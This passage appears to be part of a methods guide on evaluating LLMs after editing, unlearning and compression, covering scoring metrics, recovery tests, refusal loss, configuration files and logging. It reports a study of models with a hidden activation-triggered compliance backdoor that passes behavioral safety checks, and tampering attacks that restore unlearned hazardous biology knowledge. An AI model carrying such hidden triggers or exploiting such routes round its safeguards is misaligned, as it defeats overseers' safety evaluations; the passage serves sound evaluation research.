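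Bits per weight can be a nominal figure rather than a measure of a model's actual size. Kolbeinsson and colleagues report 4.75 bits for 75% sparsity. All their pruning figures match the formula 16(1 − *s*) + *s*, where *s* is the sparsity, which counts 16 bits for each remaining weight and 1 bit for each zero. An ordinary model file stores a zero in the same 16 bits as any other weight, so pruning saves space only if the file format and the software make use of the zeros. The extra quarter bit in the quantized models probably accounts for the step sizes. The size of the final file and the memory the model needs when it runs are worth recording along with the nominal figure.

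### Scoring an edit

Edit success measures whether the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. Generalization measures the same thing on rephrased questions, ten for each edit in Kolbeinsson and colleagues' tests. A method can rank high on one and low on the other. Of the three editors in the table, LoRA has the highest edit success (1.00) and the lowest generalization (0.71), which suggests that the model partly learned the wording of the question. MEMIT has the lowest edit success and the highest generalization.

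Both scores use token-overlap F1. Let *G* be the set of tokens in the generated answer and *T* the set in the target answer. Precision is the share of *G* that also appears in *T*, and recall is the share of *T* that appears in *G*. F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|G \cap T|}{|G| + |T|} .$$

If the target is "New York City" and each word is one token, the answer "New York City" scores 1. The answer "He was born in New York City" has seven tokens, three of them in the target, and scores 2 × 3 / (7 + 3) = 0.6. The wrong answer "New York State" shares two of its three tokens with the target and scores 0.67, more than the correct sentence. Because *G* is a set, repeated tokens count only once, so a model that writes "New York City" over and over also scores 1.

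F1 is a reasonable way to compare runs when answers are short and similar in form. An intervention that makes answers longer will lower F1 even if every answer stays correct, so a tester should also record average answer length and read a sample of the answers.

### Whether edits survive realistic use

How the model produces its answer matters even more than how the tester scores it. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual editing test with a more realistic one. Llama-3 8B edited with MEMIT scored 0.982 on zsRE in the usual test and 0.803 in the realistic one. Across three models and up to six editing methods, the average fell from 0.956 to 0.438.

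The usual test relies on teacher forcing. To check "New York City", the tester feeds the model the correct earlier tokens and looks at its prediction for each next one, so a model that gets "New" wrong still receives "New" before predicting "York". The test also stops once the answer reaches the length of the target. In real use, nobody supplies the correct tokens, and the model's own output determines where the answer ends.

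Yang and colleagues then changed the conditions one at a time, using 3,000 questions from QAEdit, a new benchmark they built from ordinary question-answering datasets. In their results for Llama-3 8B, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a fine-tuning method.

| Change to the test | MEMIT | FT-M |
|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| Add task instructions before the question | 0.907 | 0.937 |
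| Let the model continue from its own tokens | 0.786 | 0.800 |
| Have a language model judge the answer, instead of counting matching tokens | 0.704 | 0.751 |
| Let the model stop by itself | 0.529 | 0.528 |

The last change lowers scores the most. Edited models often give the right answer, then repeat it or add something false. Set-based F1 would miss the repetition, and a test that cuts the output to the target's length would miss both the repetition and the false addition.

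It's hard to tell how much this affects Kolbeinsson and colleagues' edit scores. In the main text they describe computing F1 from the output logits, which sounds like teacher forcing, but in the appendix they describe computing it from generated tokens. Anyone reproducing the work should check which method the code uses. New runs should let the model generate freely, at least for the final comparison. Yang and colleagues did not compress their edited models, so their results do not show whether quantization widens the gap.

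A team that updates its model every month should retest the old edits each time, even if it never compresses or unlearns anything, because later edits can damage earlier ones. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3 8B, applied one at a time, MEMIT scored 0.000 even in the lenient test, and FT-M scored 0.229 in the realistic one. A smaller experiment used MEMIT to add 100 facts in five batches of 20 and retested the earlier batches after each new one. Success on the first batch dropped sharply as the later batches went in.

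### Effects on unrelated answers

Kolbeinsson and colleagues measure the effect on unrelated answers with strict edit locality, the average F1 on random questions outside the edited set, scored against the reference answers. The original model scores only 0.04, so locality can drop by at most 0.04, however much damage an intervention does. The model with 75% of its weights pruned still scores 0.03, even though its MMLU accuracy is at chance.

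The low starting score may reflect the model's answering style as much as its knowledge. If the model writes 40 different tokens and includes a correct three-token answer, F1 is only 0.14. Style could also explain why fine-tuning raises locality from 0.04 to 0.11. Learning 50 facts shouldn't teach the model the answers to unrelated questions, but it may teach it to answer briefly. A rise in this score is therefore not good evidence that an edit was precise.

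Comparing the model's answers before and after the intervention would work better. For *n* unrelated questions,

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{\text{number of questions with the same answer before and after}}{n} .$$

Agreement with the unedited model's answers starts at 1 for any model, regardless of how much it knows or how it phrases its answers, so damage can show across the whole scale. Yang and colleagues' locality scores seem to measure this agreement. GRACE, an editor that keeps its changes in a separate module, scores exactly 1.000 on all three models after 1,000 edits. No model answers every unrelated question correctly, so a perfect score suggests that the reference was the unedited model's own answers. MEMIT scores 0.000 on Llama-3 8B in the same test.

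Agreement can't replace a test of accuracy, because it rewards a model for keeping its old mistakes. It also counts a harmless rewording as a change, unless the tester asks for short answers, turns off random sampling and accepts answers with the same meaning. In a composition, comparing with the original model gives the total change so far, while comparing with the model just before the latest step shows what that step did. The questions should leave out the forget set, where answers are supposed to change, and some should be close to the edits. After an edit to Michael Jordan's sport, for example, a question about his birthplace is more likely to reveal damage than one about an unrelated clock tower.

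### Whether unlearned knowledge can be recovered

A low score on the forget set shows that the model does not give the answers when asked in the usual way, but the knowledge may still be in the weights, as the recovery through quantization showed. A recovery test checks for this by changing the model slightly and repeating the same questions.

Che and colleagues ran such tests on 65 models, made with eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology from Llama-3 8B Instruct. They used five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model. Of the tampering attacks, two disturb the model's internal vectors, one prunes the model with Wanda, and three fine-tune it briefly. The original model scores 0.70 on WMDP's biology questions, and the best RMU model scores 0.26. The most effective prompt attack raises the RMU model's score to 0.34, and the most effective tampering attack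 raises it to 0.57, which is 70% of the way back to the original. In Kolbeinsson and colleagues' tests, RMU stayed near chance after 4-bit AWQ quantization, so unlearning that survives quantization may still fail against fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only TAR mostly resisted the attacks. Its score reached just 0.36 after the worst one, but its MT-Bench score was 0.12, so the model had little general ability left.

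A long fine-tuning attack could certainly teach the model new knowledge. Learning the answers from biology papers is unlikely to explain a large jump after so few examples, though, and one of the attacks trained only on WikiText. The cleanest control is to give the same fine-tuning to a model that never had the knowledge, such as the retrained model in MUSE, and count only the difference as recovery. WMDP has no such model, so the tester has to keep the attack short and use text that doesn't contain the answers.

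Tampering tests are also useful for a model that customers can reach only through prompts. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks. It also recovered at least as much as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. Testers can't try every prompt, but fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what untried prompts might recover.

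Refusals show the same gap between a model's behavior and its internals. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) trained three small chat models to keep refusing harmful requests in normal use, but to comply when a fixed vector is added to the activations at one middle layer. Without the vector, the altered models complied with at most 5% of direct harmful requests, no more than the originals did. A classifier trained to read refusal from the original models' activations couldn't tell the altered models from the originals either.

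Interventions could distinguish the altered models from the originals. When Jiang and colleagues searched for a small change to the activations that would produce compliance, the altered models complied with 54% to 86% of requests and the originals with 3% to 48%. Random changes of the same size never produced more than 12% compliance. Under harmful fine-tuning, the altered models reached 80% compliance at the first check, after five steps, while the originals took 10 to 25 steps.

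These models are artificial, and the result shows only that such a gap is possible. The same checks found no large gap between targeted and random changes in four released models with safety training. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden weakness survives quantization. Two of their methods are still useful for testing unlearning. Counting the steps needed to reach a fixed score is more informative than measuring a single score after a long attack, since enough training will break any small open model. Comparing a targeted change with a random one of equal size shows whether the model has a specific weakness or is just fragile.

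### Refusals after compression

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests late in training, and compression can weaken these refusals even without unlearning or editing. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), Llama-2-7B-Chat wrongly accepted 35% of harmful prompts at a pruning ratio of 0.3. A pruning method designed to protect the parts of the model involved in refusal reduced this to 22%. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes a model that, when asked directly for a phishing template, refused at 16 bits but wrote a complete one at 4 bits. This is a single example, so it gives no failure rate. The same paper found that pruning 10% to 20% of the weights also destabilized refusals, much more in some models than in others.

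*Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression sometimes makes a model refuse more rather than less, and that 4-bit quantization can preserve or even improve trustworthiness in some cases. A test set therefore needs harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process, as well as harmful ones. It should also include harmful requests disguised in the ways people use to get around refusals.

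Refusal scores need a utility score beside them for the same reason WMDP scores do. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports unsafe answers, needless refusals and utility together. Removing 3% of the weights in one uniform pass made the model somewhat safer, but utility fell from 8.07 to 2.70. DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, cut unsafe answers from 22.8% to 17.0% but raised needless refusals to 23.7%. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards withstand tampering, also pairs a refusal score with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

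Testers often detect refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", as *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out. This is risky after compression because a damaged model may produce nonsense, which contains no refusal phrase and so counts as a harmful answer. A model may also open with an apology and then comply, which the search can count as a refusal. A judge that reads the whole answer avoids both errors, though someone should check a sample of its verdicts. When the model writes answers about the forget set, testers should also count refusals separately, because a model that declines to answer has not necessarily forgotten.

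Kolbeinsson and colleagues did not measure refusals, and they ran most of their experiments on the base version of Llama-3 8B, which has no chat training. A composition that does well on their metrics could still remove a chat model's refusals.

### Floors and blind spots

| Measurement | What it detects | Floor and ceiling | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | Edits that fail or wear off | 0 to 1; record the score before editing (0.02 for Llama-3 8B on zsRE) | F1 gives credit for partly wrong answers and ignores repetition; teacher forcing hides errors |
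| Generalization | Edits tied to one wording | 0 to 1, with the same check before editing | Does not test reasoning from the new fact |
| Agreement on unrelated answers | Side effects | 0 to 1; starts at 1 | Rewards old mistakes; depends on which questions the tester picks |
| Forget-set knowledge | Failed or undone unlearning | 0.25 for four-choice questions; the retrained model's score on MUSE | A broken model looks like a successful one |
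| Utility (MMLU) | Loss of general ability | 0.25 to 1; compare with the original model | Misses poor writing, lost edits and recovered knowledge |
| Fluency (perplexity and written answers) | Damage to text generation | Perplexity is 1 at best and has no upper limit | Perplexity looks too good if an intervention trained on similar text |
| Size | Whether compression saves anything | 16 bits per weight before compression | Nominal bits may not match file size, memory or speed |
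| Recovery | Knowledge hidden but still present | From the unlearned model's score to the original's | Covers only the attacks tried; long fine-tuning can teach new knowledge |
| Refusals | Lost or excessive caution | 0% to 100%, separately for harmful and harmless requests | Phrase matching misreads nonsense and partial compliance |

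## Specifying the runs: combinations, order and configuration files

Each run needs at least seven measurements, so the number of runs soon limits what a team can test. That number grows quickly because the team has to test each added method or setting with all the others, in every order. Kolbeinsson and colleagues used three editors, three unlearning methods and 22 compression settings: six sparsity levels each for Wanda and SparseGPT, four bit widths for GPTQ and six for AWQ.

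| Interventions in the run | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 + 3 + 22 | 28 |
| Editing and compression | 3 × 22 × 2 orders | 132 |
| Unlearning and compression | 3 × 22 × 2 orders | 132 |
| Editing and unlearning | 3 × 3 × 2 orders | 18 |
| **Total for one or two** | | **310** |
| All three | 3 × 3 × 22 × 6 orders | 1,188 |

In the first version of their paper, Kolbeinsson and colleagues reported results from 310 compositions. The total reaches 310 only if it includes the 28 single interventions. Their definition of a composition requires at least two interventions, so there are 282 real combinations. The total must also include AWQ at 5 and 6 bits, which appear in the results tables but not in the main text's list of settings. Without these settings, the total would be 284.

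Every result that involves an editor is an average over ten batches of 50 facts. If each batch started from a fresh copy of the model, the 310 results required 1,687 finished models. The table leaves out pairs from the same category, such as pruning followed by quantization, although a team short of memory could well use both.

### Choosing which combinations to run

An obvious objection to testing combinations is that there are too many to test them all. Kolbeinsson and colleagues write that they lacked the computing resources to test every set of three, so they ran the six orders of a single triple on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3 8B. At one hour per run, 1,188 triples would take one machine about seven weeks, without repeats.

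Saving the model produced by each first step reduces the number of operations needed for the 310 results from 592 to 310, because pairs with the same first step can share that model. For example, all the pairs that begin with RMU can start from the same saved RMU model. The 28 saved models take up at most about 450 gigabytes.

Testing each intervention alone first also shows which settings to drop. Wanda and SparseGPT at 65% and 75% sparsity, and both quantizers at 2 bits, score between 0.23 and 0.27 on MMLU on their own. Nobody would deploy the resulting models, and another intervention can hardly make them worse. Dropping these six settings removes 72 pairs and 324 triples.

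A team that has already chosen one editor, one unlearning method and one compression setting needs far fewer runs. Covering every order takes 16 models: the original, three with a single intervention, six ordered pairs and six ordered triples. If the order is also fixed, eight models are enough, since each step is either applied or skipped. Comparing the eight still shows whether the steps together change a score by more or less than the sum of what each does alone.

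A researcher who wants to make a general claim about many methods has to sample. If a share *p* of all combinations fails, a random sample of *n* combinations contains at least one failure with probability

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n .$$

If 5% of combinations fail (*p* = 5%), a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. A researcher who finds none in 59 can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of combinations fail, but won't know which ones do. Failures probably cluster around particular methods, so it makes sense to draw the same number of combinations for each method rather than sample from the whole list at once.

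Good results from combining the most promising methods show that a chain of three can work, but not that chains usually do. Kolbeinsson and colleagues built their triple from MEMIT, RMU and Wanda at 25% sparsity, which they describe as the most composable method in each category. Their own counts don't support choosing Wanda over SparseGPT, the other pruning method they tested. In combination with editing, SparseGPT did better on eight scores and Wanda on six. In combination with unlearning, they tied at four each.

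As a first check on whether order matters, a tester can run one sequence and its reverse, such as edit → unlearn → compress and compress → unlearn → edit. Together, the two runs cover every pair of steps in both orders. If the results differ, the other four orders can show which pair is responsible. If they agree, that is weaker evidence that order doesn't matter, because two effects may have cancelled out.

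### What "compress first" means

MEMIT → AWQ means editing the model, then quantizing it. The reverse, AWQ → MEMIT, can involve steps that the notation omits. A 4-bit file stores each weight as a small whole number, plus a step size for each group of weights, and most edits would move a weight to a value that no whole number represents. Kolbeinsson and colleagues therefore decompressed some of their compressed models before editing or unlearning them, then compressed them again with the same technique. In such cases, AWQ → MEMIT means AWQ → decompress → MEMIT → AWQ, so the edit is rounded in both orders.

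Decompression does not bring back the original weights. It only writes the rounded values in a 16-bit format. Take a weight of 0.34 in a group with a step of 0.1, and an edit that adds 0.04:

- **Edit first.** The weight becomes 0.38 and rounds to 0.4. Without the edit it would have rounded to 0.3, so the edit survives, enlarged.
- **Compress first.** The weight rounds to 0.3. The edit raises it to 0.34, and the second compression rounds it back to 0.3, so the edit is gone.

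A decompressed weight is exactly equal to a permitted value, so if the second compression uses the same permitted values, round-to-nearest erases every change smaller than half a step. Even a small change made before the first rounding sometimes moves a weight across a rounding boundary and changes the rounded result.

The permitted values often change, though. An edit may alter the largest weight in a group, which sets the step size, and AWQ searches for its scaling again each time. This may partly explain why results differ so much between quantizers. At 4 bits, Kolbeinsson and colleagues report an edit success of 0.99 for AWQ → fine-tuning and 0.44 for GPTQ → fine-tuning, while fine-tuning alone scores 0.99. The GPTQ score may be low because fine-tuning worked badly on the rounded model, or because the second round of GPTQ erased a successful edit. Scoring the model before and after recompression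 would distinguish the two.

Pruning raises a similar problem, because MEMIT changes nearly every entry of the matrices it edits and so fills in the zeros. The tester can reapply the old pattern of zeros or rescore all the weights to choose a new one, which gives a different model. Wanda at 25% sparsity has 12.25 bits per weight in every combination in the study, as the sparsity implies, so the reported size doesn't show how the zeros were handled.

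A log should therefore list every operation. For a triple that starts with compression, Wanda → RMU → MEMIT could mean pruning again after both later steps or only once at the end:

- Wanda → RMU → Wanda → MEMIT → Wanda
- Wanda → RMU → MEMIT → Wanda

Kolbeinsson and colleagues' sentence on recompression does not specify which of these they ran or which compressed models needed it.

Testing compress → edit matters for anyone who has only the compressed copy of a model, for example because they downloaded a 4-bit version. A team that still has the uncompressed weights and needs to update facts months after release can edit those weights and quantize the result, which is edit → compress.

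### From default files to a resolved configuration

Few people type out every setting for 310 runs. They put the settings in text files, and a program reads the files and builds each run from them. The code for the study, hartvigsen-group's *Intervention Composability Evaluation Harness* (2024), does this with Hydra and can send its results to Weights & Biases (W&B), a service for tracking experiments. W&B describes Hydra as an open-source Python framework that builds a layered configuration out of smaller parts and lets users override it from files or the command line. A run takes shape in four steps:

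1. **Defaults.** The program reads a main file, here `conf/config.yaml`, which holds a default model and default settings for the interventions.
2. **Groups.** Related settings can sit in files of their own, such as one for each model or each machine. The main file lists the ones to load. Where two files set the same value, the one that loads later wins. In NVIDIA's *config composition*, a guide to an evaluation tool that works in a similar way, the main file loads last unless the user moves it, so its values take priority over those in the files it lists.
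3. **Overrides.** Anything the user types on the command line replaces the value from the files. For instance, `wbits=8` asks for 8-bit weights.
4. **Resolved configuration.** The result is a single complete list of settings, with a final value for each. This list determines the run.

The command that starts a run is much shorter than the resolved configuration, and that makes it easy to compare two runs that differ in more than the tester intended. Suppose that the default file sets `wbits` to 4 (an invented value) and that a tester wants to know whether the order of editing and quantization matters at 8 bits:

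```
# Run A: edit, then compress
python main.py interventions=[edit,compress] edit=memit compress=awq wbits=8

# Run B: compress, then edit
python main.py interventions=[compress,edit] edit=memit compress=awq
```

The tester forgot to set `wbits=8` in run B, so run B uses 4 bits. In the published results, MEMIT → AWQ at 8 bits has an edit success of 0.94 and AWQ → MEMIT at 4 bits has 0.92, so compressing first would look slightly worse. With both at 8 bits, compressing first is slightly better, because AWQ → MEMIT scores 0.98. Differences this small could partly be noise, but more repeats would not fix the mistake, since every repeat would use the same wrong setting. Comparing the two resolved configurations line by line would reveal it, as would comparing the sizes of the models, which are 8.25 and 4.25 bits per weight.

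Such slips are easy to make. In the instructions for the study's code, Hartvigsen-group give the option for choosing a compression method as `compression=awq` in the text but `compress=awq` in the commands. Hydra normally rejects a setting that the configuration doesn't contain, so the wrong name should stop the run. A program that doesn't check setting names might ignore it and compress the model with the default method. The instructions also never state that the list in square brackets sets the order of application, though nothing else in the commands could.

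The code has a few other gaps that affect reuse. The table of supported methods omits GA and GD, two of the study's ten. The section on saving models contains only "TODO", so a team that wants to reuse the model from a first step should check whether the code can save it. W&B logging is off by default, and RMU needs extra data that the user must download by hand. The quantizers are modified versions of two public packages, AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ, because hartvigsen-group needed to quantize the same model more than once. With the ordinary versions, the compress-first runs may fail or behave differently.

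### Settings that do not match

A resolved configuration also guards against mistakes in the write-up. Kolbeinsson and colleagues state that they chose the settings for GA and GD by grid search, trying every combination of listed values. The chosen learning rate for both methods is 5 × 10⁻⁵, but the list contains only 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻³ and 5 × 10⁻³. The listed values on either side of the chosen one differ by a factor of 200.

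The most likely explanation is a typing error. The two large values are higher than the peak learning rate for training Llama-3 8B from scratch, 3 × 10⁻⁴, and would probably wreck the model. If they should be 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, the list is ordinary and includes the chosen value. But a reader can't be sure, and the learning rate matters a great deal in this field. Zhang and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ for the unlearning that 4-bit rounding undid and 10⁻⁴ for the method they designed to survive it.

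The study reports two retain weights for GD, 40 and 400, so it is similarly unclear which one was used. A tenfold difference could determine whether the model forgets too little or too much. Someone reproducing the study can run both values and see which comes closer to the published scores for GD alone, 0.26 on WMDP and 0.52 on MMLU. A saved configuration would have made these two extra runs unnecessary.

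### Unequal tuning

A comparison can be unfair if some methods had more tuning than others, even when the settings are reported correctly. The lists in the paper allow 28 combinations of settings for GA, 50 for RMU and 308 for GD. Kolbeinsson and colleagues report no such search for the editors, and for MEMIT they kept close to the settings of its original implementation. When GD beats GA, the larger search may be part of the reason. The extra combinations come from the retain weight, which GA doesn't have, so the comparison is less lopsided than it looks, but GD still had many more chances to find a good balance between forgetting and utility.

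More seriously, Kolbeinsson and colleagues describe a search for settings on Llama-3 8B but mention no separate search on its compressed versions. They conclude that compressed models are harder to unlearn. That may be true, but settings that suit a 16-bit model may not suit a pruned or quantized one, and this could explain some of the difficulty. RMU left the model unchanged or badly damaged it under most of the settings they tried, so even a small mismatch could make it fail.

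An experiment with fixed settings shows what happens when a team applies a standard recipe to a compressed model. A second experiment, which tunes the method again for each order with the same number of attempts, shows what each order can achieve. If unlearning after compression fails in the first experiment but works in the second, the problem is the recipe. For a fair comparison, the second experiment also needs one rule for choosing the best attempt, such as the lowest WMDP score among models that lose no more than three points on MMLU, and the questions used for that choice should differ from those in the final test.

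Sometimes tuning fails altogether. Kolbeinsson and colleagues repeated part of their study on two other models, Mistral 7B Instruct and Yi 1.5 9B Chat, but could not find settings that made RMU work on Yi, so they left those results blank. For unlearning, their finding that most patterns carry over to similar models is therefore based only on Llama and Mistral.

The failure doesn't prove that RMU cannot work on Yi. RMU's distance setting, *c*, has to suit the size of the model's activations. On Llama, the search covered the retain weight, the layer and the length of training, and left everything else, including *c*, at its default. If the search on Yi did the same, *c* may have been wrong for that model. Kolbeinsson and colleagues do not list what they tried. A blank cell would be more useful with the number of attempts, the range of each setting and the best scores reached beside it. A team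 using Yi could then tell whether to keep searching or pick another method.

### Shared harnesses

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using the same software. Several existing packages serve different purposes. OpenUnlearning collects unlearning methods and tests, including MUSE. Like the study's own code, it uses Hydra, which lets a user name a ready-made experiment and override individual settings, such as the unlearning method or the number of passes over the data. This suits comparisons between methods, because two runs can share one experiment file and differ in a single line.

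EasyEdit does a similar job for knowledge editing, and Kolbeinsson and colleagues took their questions about unrelated facts from it. The package originally relied on teacher forcing, and its developers announced an additional form of evaluation in March 2025, so two papers that report "edit success, measured with EasyEdit" could mean different tests.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) present *pyvene*, a library in which an intervention is a change to a model's internal activations, made mainly to find out how the model works and where it stores knowledge. It does not replace a harness for editing or compression, but two of its features would be useful in one. The user writes each intervention as a small structured list of settings, which Stanford NLP say can be saved and shared along with the model. The user can also specify whether several interventions act in parallel or in sequence. A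 harness for compositions needs a similar explicit setting, because a list of methods without an order does not define a run.

The study's own code chains all three kinds of intervention, while OpenUnlearning and EasyEdit each concentrate on one. A team might therefore unlearn with OpenUnlearning, edit with EasyEdit and quantize with a third package. This is reasonable as long as one program tests the model at every stage. If each package tests its own step, the question wording and scoring rules change along with the model, and the tester can't tell which change affected the scores.

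A shared harness also affects scores. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, measured how much the surrounding software changes the scores of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools. They moved seven existing benchmarks into one framework, kept each benchmark's rules for success, and gave every model the same general instructions and way of calling tools. Then they compared the new scores with the published ones.

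Scores changed a lot in both directions. On a set of database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 36.7% to 63.3%. The original benchmark had models write their actions as plain text, and many failures came from text that the program could not read. On three sets of customer-service tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 fell by 23.8, 35.5 and 11.1 points. Rankings could change too. On a test of retail customer service, GPT-4o originally beat GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0%, but in the shared framework it lost by 28.7% to 55.7%.

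These differences may not come from the framework alone. The original scores are the published ones, so the model versions may have changed since. Settings are also hard to report correctly. Zhu and colleagues write that each agent had at most 20 steps per task, yet their table shows averages of up to 34.6 steps. The limit may have applied to part of a task, or some benchmarks may have had a different one, but in either case the stated limit does not fully describe the runs.

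The same effect can probably change safety scores. Zhu and colleagues included a safety benchmark for agents, Agent-SafetyBench, among the seven. If an agent attempts a harmful action in a format that the harness can't parse, the action doesn't run and the agent looks safe. A harness that parsed the same attempt correctly would count it as harmful. Compressed models may make more formatting mistakes than the originals, so a 4-bit agent could get a better safety score just because more of its harmful actions fail to run.

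In practice, a study of compositions should keep the harness fixed and treat it as one of the settings. Zhu and colleagues divide every configuration into two parts, one for the benchmark and its execution and one for the agent. A similar split works here, with one part for the changes to the model and another for the tests. The part for the tests should be identical in all runs being compared. Testing a few of the models in a second harness would show whether the main conclusions depend on the first.

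### The fields of a configuration

A complete configuration should let another team rebuild the model and repeat the tests without guessing. The example below describes AWQ → MEMIT with recompression, using some values from the study and some illustrative ones.

```yaml
model:
  name: meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3-8B
  revision: "exact version of the weights"
  precision: bfloat16

steps:                              # every operation, in order
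  - method: awq
    bits: 4
    group_size: 128
    calibration: "file, sample size, checksum"
  - method: decompress
    precision: bfloat16
  - method: memit
    layers: [4, 5, 6, 7, 8]
    lambda: 15000
    facts: "file, batch number, checksum"
  - method: awq
    bits: 4
    group_size: 128
    calibration: "file, sample size, checksum"
    scaling: recomputed             # or reused from the first step

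tuning:
  tuned_on: "uncompressed model"
  values_tried: "full list for each setting"
  attempts: 50
  selection_rule: "how the winner was chosen, and on which questions"

evaluation:                         # identical in every run
  harness: "name and version"
  test_after_steps: [1, 3, 4]
  prompts: "template and worked examples"
  generation: {sampling: off, max_tokens: 40, teacher_forcing: off}
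  scoring: "F1, exact match or a judge model, with version"

software:
  code_version: "commit"
  packages: "names and versions, including local changes"
  hardware: "type and number of graphics cards"
seed: 0
```

A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change. Checksums are worth recording for the facts, the forget and retain sets and the calibration text, because someone can replace the data in a file without changing its name. RMU's data, which is downloaded by hand, is an obvious candidate.

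The configuration file needs an entry for precision even when nobody intends to compress the model, because every number format rounds. Near 0.02, neighboring values in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, are about 0.00012 apart. If a program stores a weight of that size in bfloat16 and keeps no more precise copy, a single update of 0.00001 leaves the weight unchanged. Kolbeinsson and colleagues ran fine-tuning in bfloat16 and LoRA in 32-bit numbers, so the two editors differ in precision as well as method.

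Studies should list the layers each method changes for every run, not just once for the whole study. In an additional experiment, Kolbeinsson and colleagues made RMU and MEMIT change the same layers to see whether the overlap would cause interference, but they do not state which layers. RMU normally changes layer 3 and MEMIT layers 4 to 8, so at least one method must have been moved from its usual layers, and anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which one.

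## Logging, repeated runs and consistency checks

A configuration lists the settings for a run, and a log records what happened during it. A tester needs both, because a program can load the wrong saved model even when every setting is correct. Several results in the two main studies contradict each other, and a tester could probably find out why from a log. These results include the largest order effect reported between MEMIT and a compression method, and some of the evidence that quantization restores knowledge.

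### What to log

The log should record a checksum of the weights before and after each step. In MEMIT → AWQ, the checksum of MEMIT's output should match the checksum of AWQ's input. If it doesn't, the program quantized a model other than the one MEMIT produced.

The log also needs the code version, the seeds (the numbers that start each random process), the calibration text, the numerical precision, the hardware and every score before and after the step. The record below covers the second step of MEMIT → AWQ at 8 bits. The scores come from Kolbeinsson and colleagues, and the other values are only examples.

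```json
{
  "run": "memit-awq8-03",
  "resolved_config": "configs/memit-awq8-03.yaml",
  "code": {"commit": "a41c9e2", "uncommitted_changes": false},
  "step": {
    "number": 2,
    "operation": "awq, 8 bits",
    "weights_in": "sha256:7be1...",
    "weights_out": "sha256:c093...",
    "calibration": "sha256:51fa..."
  },
  "seeds": {"facts": 3, "calibration": 11, "evaluation": 0},
  "inference": {"precision": "bfloat16", "gpus": "1 x A100", "batch_size": 8},
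  "scores": {
    "edit_success":   {"before": 0.89, "after": 0.94},
    "generalization": {"before": 0.85, "after": 0.90},
    "wmdp":           {"before": 0.57, "after": 0.57},
    "mmlu":           {"before": 0.61, "after": 0.61},
    "perplexity":     {"before": 5.57, "after": 5.56}
  },
  "answers": "answers/memit-awq8-03-step2.jsonl"
}
```

W&B recommend logging the Hydra configuration together with the scores, so that every setting appears beside the results. The program has to convert the configuration to an ordinary Python dictionary first and pass it in when the run starts:

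```python
settings = OmegaConf.to_container(cfg, resolve=True, throw_on_missing=True)
run = wandb.init(project="compositions", config=settings)
```

The two options come from an older W&B page. The first replaces references to other settings with their final values, and the second stops the run if a required value is missing. The example on that page also assigns the result to `run.config` after the run has started, which is best avoided because the newer page describes `run.config` as read-only.

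Answers to individual questions take up more space than averages, but they make small differences much easier to judge. Suppose that a step lowers WMDP accuracy by 1 point, or 33 of the 3,260 questions. If the model lost 133 correct answers and gained 100, then 233 answers changed. Without a real effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the gap between losses and gains would typically be about √233 ≈ 15. A gap of 33 is more than twice that. If the model instead lost 533 correct answers and gained 500, the typical gap would be √1,033 ≈ 32, and 33 would be unremarkable. The averages are identical in the two cases. (Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test.)

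### The no-change check

In a no-change check, the tester applies a step that should alter almost nothing, then looks for scores that moved anyway. Quantization to 8 bits is a good candidate in Kolbeinsson and colleagues' setup, because both GPTQ and AWQ at 8 bits leave every reported quality score of the original Llama-3 8B the same to two decimal places. It should therefore do little to an edited or unlearned model.

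| First intervention | Score | No quantization | 8-bit GPTQ | 8-bit AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | MMLU | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning | Edit success | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MEMIT | Edit success | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MEMIT | Generalization | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| LoRA | Perplexity | 19.25 | 18.86 | 15.25 |
| GA | WMDP | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| GD | MMLU | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| GD | Perplexity | 4.48 | over 200 | over 900 |

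Rounding the weights shouldn't improve MEMIT's edits, so the rise from 0.89 to 0.94 suggests noise of about five points. The 0.89 probably came from a different set of edited models than the one used for both GPTQ and AWQ. These two methods round weights differently, yet their scores agree on both edit success and generalization, so the quantizers are probably not the source of the noise.

This matters when calculating the effect of a second step. After 4-bit AWQ, the MEMIT model has an edit success of 0.93. Quantization seems to have raised edit success by four points if the baseline is 0.89, but lowered it by one if the baseline is 0.94. The baseline should always be the same saved model that went into the second step.

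GD fails the check much more badly. Its MMLU score falls from 0.52 to 0.35, and its perplexity rises from 4.48 to several hundred at least. (The true perplexities may be far larger. The exponents in that column seem to have lost a digit, because the tables write out numbers as large as 27,645,056,122,880 in full.)

GD followed by 25% pruning scores 0.58 on MMLU, six points above GD alone, and GD followed by any of the three editors scores 0.58 or 0.59. Neither pruning nor a batch of 50 factual edits should teach a model general knowledge. The pruning result is also evidence against the explanation that GD produces a model so fragile that even slight rounding can break it, because pruning 25% of the weights disturbs the original model more than 8-bit quantization does.

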